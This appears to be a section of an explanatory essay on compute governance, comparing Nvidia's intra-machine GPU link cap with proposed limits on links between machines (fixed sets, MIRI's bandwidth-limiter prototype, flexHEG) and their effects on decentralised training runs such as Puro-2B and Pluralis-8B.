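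Answers are text, so uploading them takes little bandwidth. The weights take up 64 GB at two bytes per parameter, so downloading them takes 43 minutes at 200 Mb/s. But machines can download them in the background while generating answers with a slightly older version. In pretraining, by contrast, a worker can't start on a microbatch until the previous stage's activations arrive.

Jaghouar and colleagues write that the machines producing answers "can run on consumer-grade GPUs", which doesn't establish which cards took part. The model's weights need twice the memory of an RTX 5090, so a single consumer card could not have held them. A version compressed to 4 bits would fit, but the team's verification system is designed to detect and reject answers from such versions. A machine with consumer cards would therefore need at least three of them, which makes the cap on links between them relevant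 again.

Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes reinforcement learning in which scattered Macs generated the answers and a data-centre GPU updated the weights. A Mac's processor and GPU share one large memory, so a single machine can hold models that don't fit on any consumer graphics card. Pluralis says that generating answers often takes more than 90% of the time in this kind of training.

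The effect of the cap depends on how the machine divides the model among its graphics cards. Suppose four RTX 5090s share each layer of a 32B model with 64 layers. Generating one token requires 128 all-reduces of six steps each. With the delays that the Puro-2B team measured, those steps add about 11 milliseconds under the cap and 0.3 milliseconds with P2P. Reading the weights from GPU memory takes about 9 milliseconds, so the cap would roughly halve the speed. If each card instead holds a group of successive layers, each token needs only three transfers between cards, and the machine can keep all four cards busy by working on several batches of answers at once.

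## Policies that limit links between machines instead

Nvidia's cap slows the links between GPUs inside a machine but not the network between machines. Several AI governance researchers have proposed the reverse, which would let chips communicate freely within a small group but make the connections between groups very slow. Their proposals mostly concern data-centre chips. Extending the idea to gaming cards raises practical problems, and researchers disagree about whether those cards need any limit.

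### The fixed set

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at the think tank RAND proposed a mechanism called the "fixed set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each AI chip belongs to a predefined pod and is allowed to connect only to the other chips in that pod. Links inside the pod run at full speed, while communication outside it is severely limited. A secure hardware component confirms the configuration, and the chips stop working if they detect an added chip or altered firmware.

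The purpose is to stop owners from joining many pods into a supercomputer for training frontier models. A single pod is still useful for running models and for smaller training jobs. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a more flexible version, in which each chip has a cryptographic identity and a regulator sets how many other chips each one may communicate with.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest limiting links between machines to check that countries keep an agreement not to train large models. They give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and an outside connection that can carry the text a model reads and writes, but not training gradients. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but wouldn't have to see any code.

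A pod of that size could still do a good deal of training. At 400 teraFLOP/s per chip, the speed assumed earlier for DeepSeek's H800s, 128 chips would perform about 4.4×10²³ operations in 100 days, nearly as many as Covenant-72B took. They would need about 60 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a model. A fixed set therefore limits the size of a training run, and the limit depends on the number of chips in the pod.

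Elsewhere in their paper, O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have bought gaming cards in large numbers and connected them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms. They suggest that chip companies might therefore want to monitor how customers use their products, to help keep each product in its intended market. This commercial argument for monitoring gaming cards doesn't require fixed sets.

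### A prototype with four GPUs

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, complains that engineers have hardly examined the hardware mechanisms that policy proposals rely on. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) begin to fill that gap for network limits with a July 2026 prototype, described in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Scher supervised the work, and the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies ways to prevent AI catastrophes, published it.

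Sarbakysh and Moskvin used two machines with two A100s each, connected by 100 Gb/s Ethernet, without NVLink or GPUDirect RDMA. They list this setup as a weakness because data centres normally have much faster links, but it makes the test more relevant to consumer cards.

Software on each machine recorded how much data that machine sent and received. The table shows the approximate traffic between machines after the models had loaded.

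| Workload | Traffic between machines |
|---|---|
| Training language models (Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller mixture-of-experts model) | 2–3 GB/s |
| Generating text | 10 KB/s |
| Generating images, one request every two seconds | peaks of 700 KB/s |
| Proposed limit | 1 MB/s |

Training produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as generating text. One of the 8B training runs moved more than 10 TB between the machines. Transferring 10 TB takes about an hour and a half at 2 GB/s and nearly four months at 1 MB/s. The monitoring also detected a run that used DiLoCo.

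Such a limit has some practical advantages. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that an engineering team could install the software in a couple of person-weeks. The software measures only the amount of traffic, so companies could still encrypt everything they send. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also point out that Anthropic already uses bandwidth limits to make it harder for thieves to copy a model's weights out of a data centre.

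The right limit depends on the size of the pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 GPUs running DeepSeek's R1 at full speed would exchange about 1.4 MB/s of text with the outside world, more than the proposed limit of 1 MB/s. Loading a model is a bigger problem, because the 70-billion-parameter model they used to generate text is 140 GB at two bytes per parameter and would take 39 hours to load at that limit. They suggest allowing occasional bursts, or having the inspector approve each model before it enters the pod.

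Sarbakysh and Moskvin's main caveats concern scale and security. They tested small models on four GPUs, whereas companies often run models on dozens of GPUs across many machines. The prototype runs only as software on the developer's own machines, so the developer being checked controls both the measurement and the report. They say it is not ready for production and needs a more secure implementation. They mention a parallel project by Amodo that put the limiter on separate network processors.

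They are also unsure whether the gap between training and generating will last. It is clearest for pretraining, and they leave open how well limits would work for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating answers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is more pessimistic. It rates bandwidth caps as likely ineffective against capable and determined developers, and favors tracking chips and restricting memory and computing power on unregistered hardware.

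### The same run under each restriction

The two kinds of restriction would have affected Puro-2B's training differently. In its second phase, which lasted 7.2 days, each of the twelve machines sent about 7.8 GB per update. The table gives estimates of how long that phase would have taken under different restrictions if the machines had still exchanged gradients at every update.

| Restriction | Days for the second phase |
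|---|---|
| None (the actual run, on a 400 Gb/s network) | 7.2 |
| Nvidia's standard driver | 8–9 |
| 10 Gb/s network | 18 |
| 1 MB/s limit on each machine | about 14,000 (38 years) |

The proposed limit would have made it pointless to connect the machines at all. A low-communication optimizer would narrow these differences.

Even a perfect limit on links between machines would not have prevented a model like Puro-2B. At the speed of the first phase, a single machine with eight RTX 5090s could have done the entire run in about 100 days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that network limits don't stop training inside the group of chips they surround. For consumer cards, that group would be one machine, so the cap on links inside it would be the only remaining restriction on communication.

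### Where a limit could go in a consumer machine

A fixed set needs a boundary that all traffic between pods has to cross. Manufacturers could build one into a sealed rack of data-centre chips, but a gaming PC has no obvious place for it.

An RTX 5090 has no network port, so everything it sends or receives travels over PCIe, including the images and 3D models that a game loads from disk. If that connection were limited to 1 MB/s, filling the card's 32 GB of memory would take nine hours, and nobody could use the card for games or anything else.

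The network card is a separate part, often built into the motherboard, and it handles all the computer's traffic. O'Gara and colleagues note that network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. A network card therefore cannot reliably distinguish gradients that started on a GPU from a video file that started on a disk, particularly if the data are encrypted, so the limit would have to apply to all traffic.

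Software such as the graphics driver could in principle monitor both the GPU and the network, but the owner of a PC controls its software. Sarbakysh and Moskvin identify this weakness in their own prototype. Consumers also replace graphics cards, sell them second-hand and move them between computers. O'Gara and colleagues consider it an open question how a fixed set of chips could accommodate replacements for broken ones, even in a data centre.

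A limit on all traffic would be expensive for people who don't train AI models:

- A gamer would need 28 hours to download a 100 GB game, compared with 13 minutes on a 1 Gb/s connection.
- A researcher would need nearly 12 days to copy a terabyte of data from one machine to another. Experiments like MEPipe, in which each machine needed about 15 Gb/s, would be impossible.
- A small firm that generates images for customers could exceed the limit at about one image per second, if traffic grows in proportion to the requests in the MIRI test.

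Raising the limit would help these users but make the limit less effective. Contributors to Pluralis-8B needed 200 Mb/s (25 MB/s), which is 25 times the proposed limit of 1 MB/s, and many homes have faster connections. To prevent this kind of volunteer training, a government would have to limit PCs with powerful graphics cards to less than normal broadband speeds.

A government could instead regulate the equipment that connects many machines. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests controlling high-capacity switches, which clusters of chips with slow links might need for fast networking. Few homes have such switches, so few gamers would be affected. Slower switches would also have slowed Puro-2B's training far more than Nvidia's driver restrictions did. But universities and companies also use fast switches for storage and scientific simulations. O'Gara and colleagues ask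 how regulators could avoid harming these users but don't yet have an answer.

Regulators also can't infer the speed of a buyer's network from the GPUs. NVLink is part of the chip, but buyers purchase the network separately and can upgrade it later. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the cost of such an upgrade at around 10–20% of the whole system's cost. Sellers of graphics cards can therefore control the links inside a machine but not the network around it, which helps explain why Nvidia's cap applies to those links.

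### Whether consumer cards need a limit

IAPS takes the possibility of large consumer clusters seriously. It estimates that high-end consumer cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. It expects that, with substantial engineering, their throughput would be only somewhat lower. A well-funded Chinese effort could acquire hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years, though IAPS considers the scenario with the heaviest investment implausible because it would provoke tighter controls. Better policy and enforcement could cut the number of cards to about a third.

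IAPS concludes that such a stockpile could quickly reproduce GPT-4 but not keep up with the frontier. Reproducing GPT-4 that quickly would depend on keeping many thousands of capped cards busy on one model. Puro-2B used 96. In the earlier estimates for a 70B model, 2,560 capped cards took twice as long as cards with NVLink. IAPS's conclusion may be right, but nobody has shown that a cluster of gaming cards can work efficiently at that scale.

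IAPS recommends that the US keep treating consumer and data-centre chips differently for now, because chip designers can design products that fall just outside any precise technical definition. It also asks manufacturers to make the two kinds of product more distinct, so that regulators can target data-centre chips more accurately. Consumer cards already differ in that they lack NVLink and have P2P disabled. However, the driver restrictions would have raised Puro-2B's cost by only an estimated 10% to 22%, so slowing the internal links further would do little to deter someone training a small model. The cards' small memory is a bigger difference.

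Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, reach a more relaxed conclusion. Their report is about flexHEG, a proposed secure processor attached to each AI chip that could prove to outsiders how the owner uses the chip, or enforce rules about it. They would require it on powerful data-centre chips but think governments could probably exempt consumer GPUs, for several reasons:

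- Intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would probably notice if a government or large company used consumer cards on a large scale.
- There are probably too few consumer cards for a sufficiently large stockpile, and a single buyer taking a large share of them would be conspicuous.
- Criminals could use small numbers of cards to run or fine-tune models, but they would be unlikely to have the weights of the most powerful ones if flexHEG protected those weights.
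- Governments couldn't realistically recall the cards people already own, so restrictions on new ones would achieve little.

Aarne and Petrie make the exemption conditional on "reasonable efforts" to limit how useful consumer cards are for large-scale computing and to stop any single actor from stockpiling them. They mention a small tax on general-purpose features such as high-bandwidth networking, which would encourage companies to sell most consumer AI chips in restricted devices like games consoles. Buyers who need those features could still pay more for them, so the cost to researchers and small firms would be much lower than under a universal speed limit.

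They also say that large numbers of home computers are unlikely ever to be a feasible way to train models that are very powerful by the standards of their time. Pluralis-8B doesn't contradict this, because it was far smaller than the leading models of 2026 and Pluralis supplied much of the computing power itself. But "ever" is a strong claim, given how quickly the methods have improved.

Part of the disagreement between IAPS and Aarne and Petrie comes from their different goals. IAPS is concerned with export controls, which are meant to deny China significant AI capabilities, so a stockpile that can reproduce GPT-4 counts as a failure. Aarne and Petrie want to govern only the most powerful models, so they can tolerate that stockpile as long as those models have advanced beyond GPT-4. IAPS estimates that the stockpile would provide no more than about a fifth as much computing power as China's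 own AI chips. They still disagree about how many cards a determined buyer could get, which in both accounts matters more than how the cards communicate.

### An argument for watching the links inside

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, come close to defending the intra-machine cap. They distinguish between distributed and decentralised training, which policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation combines several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, community members contribute computing power without a central coordinator.

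The distinction affects who could apply a network limit. A company that trains across several sites has data centres that inspectors can visit. A fully decentralised network would have no site or owner, and Kryś and colleagues warn that it might have no off-switch. In 2025 they found that no training system was fully decentralised. Pluralis-8B wasn't either. Pluralis decided who could join, so a government could still have addressed its rules to the company.

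Kryś and colleagues expect computing power and export controls to remain important. Low-communication methods change where developers can use chips but don't reduce how many they need, and the largest companies can adopt any improvement that helps smaller groups. They suggest that policymakers might consider networking equipment inside machines, and the bandwidth and latency of GPU memory, when designing export controls.

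The suggestion is undeveloped, but there is a reasonable argument for it. Low-communication optimizers don't reduce the traffic among GPUs that share one copy of a model. Controls on servers with fast internal links would have excluded some participants in Covenant-72B, or at least made participation harder.

Later evidence weakens the argument, since RoundPipe did well without NVLink and Pluralis-8B didn't use links between GPUs inside a machine. Kryś and colleagues asked whether researchers could find low-communication versions of pipeline parallelism, and Pluralis' method, which compresses activations, is one. Controls on links inside a machine would still affect very large models, for which splitting layers across GPUs is most useful.

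### US rules and bills

The US dropped link speed from its export controls in 2023. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the government believed that chips designed to stay below the old limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new criteria also covered the fastest gaming chips, because of their arithmetic performance.

The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register follows the same approach. It allows case-by-case review of exports to China and Macau for chips below two thresholds, one for processing performance and one for memory bandwidth (6,500 GB/s). Kryś and colleagues recommended watching memory bandwidth, among other properties, but neither threshold concerns links between chips.

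Bills in Congress have also focused on other things. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft bill on security mechanisms for data-centre AI chips that explicitly excludes consumer hardware. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes another bill, which would extend export controls to some foreign customers who use American computing power remotely. The bill would regulate who uses the chips, regardless of how they are connected.

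Link limits are still proposed as a condition of export licences. The policy site rebuilding.tech lists fixed sets and bandwidth restrictions among the conditions the US could attach to sales of AI chips abroad. It warns that some of the listed mechanisms could take years to develop securely and recommends giving manufacturers time to comply.
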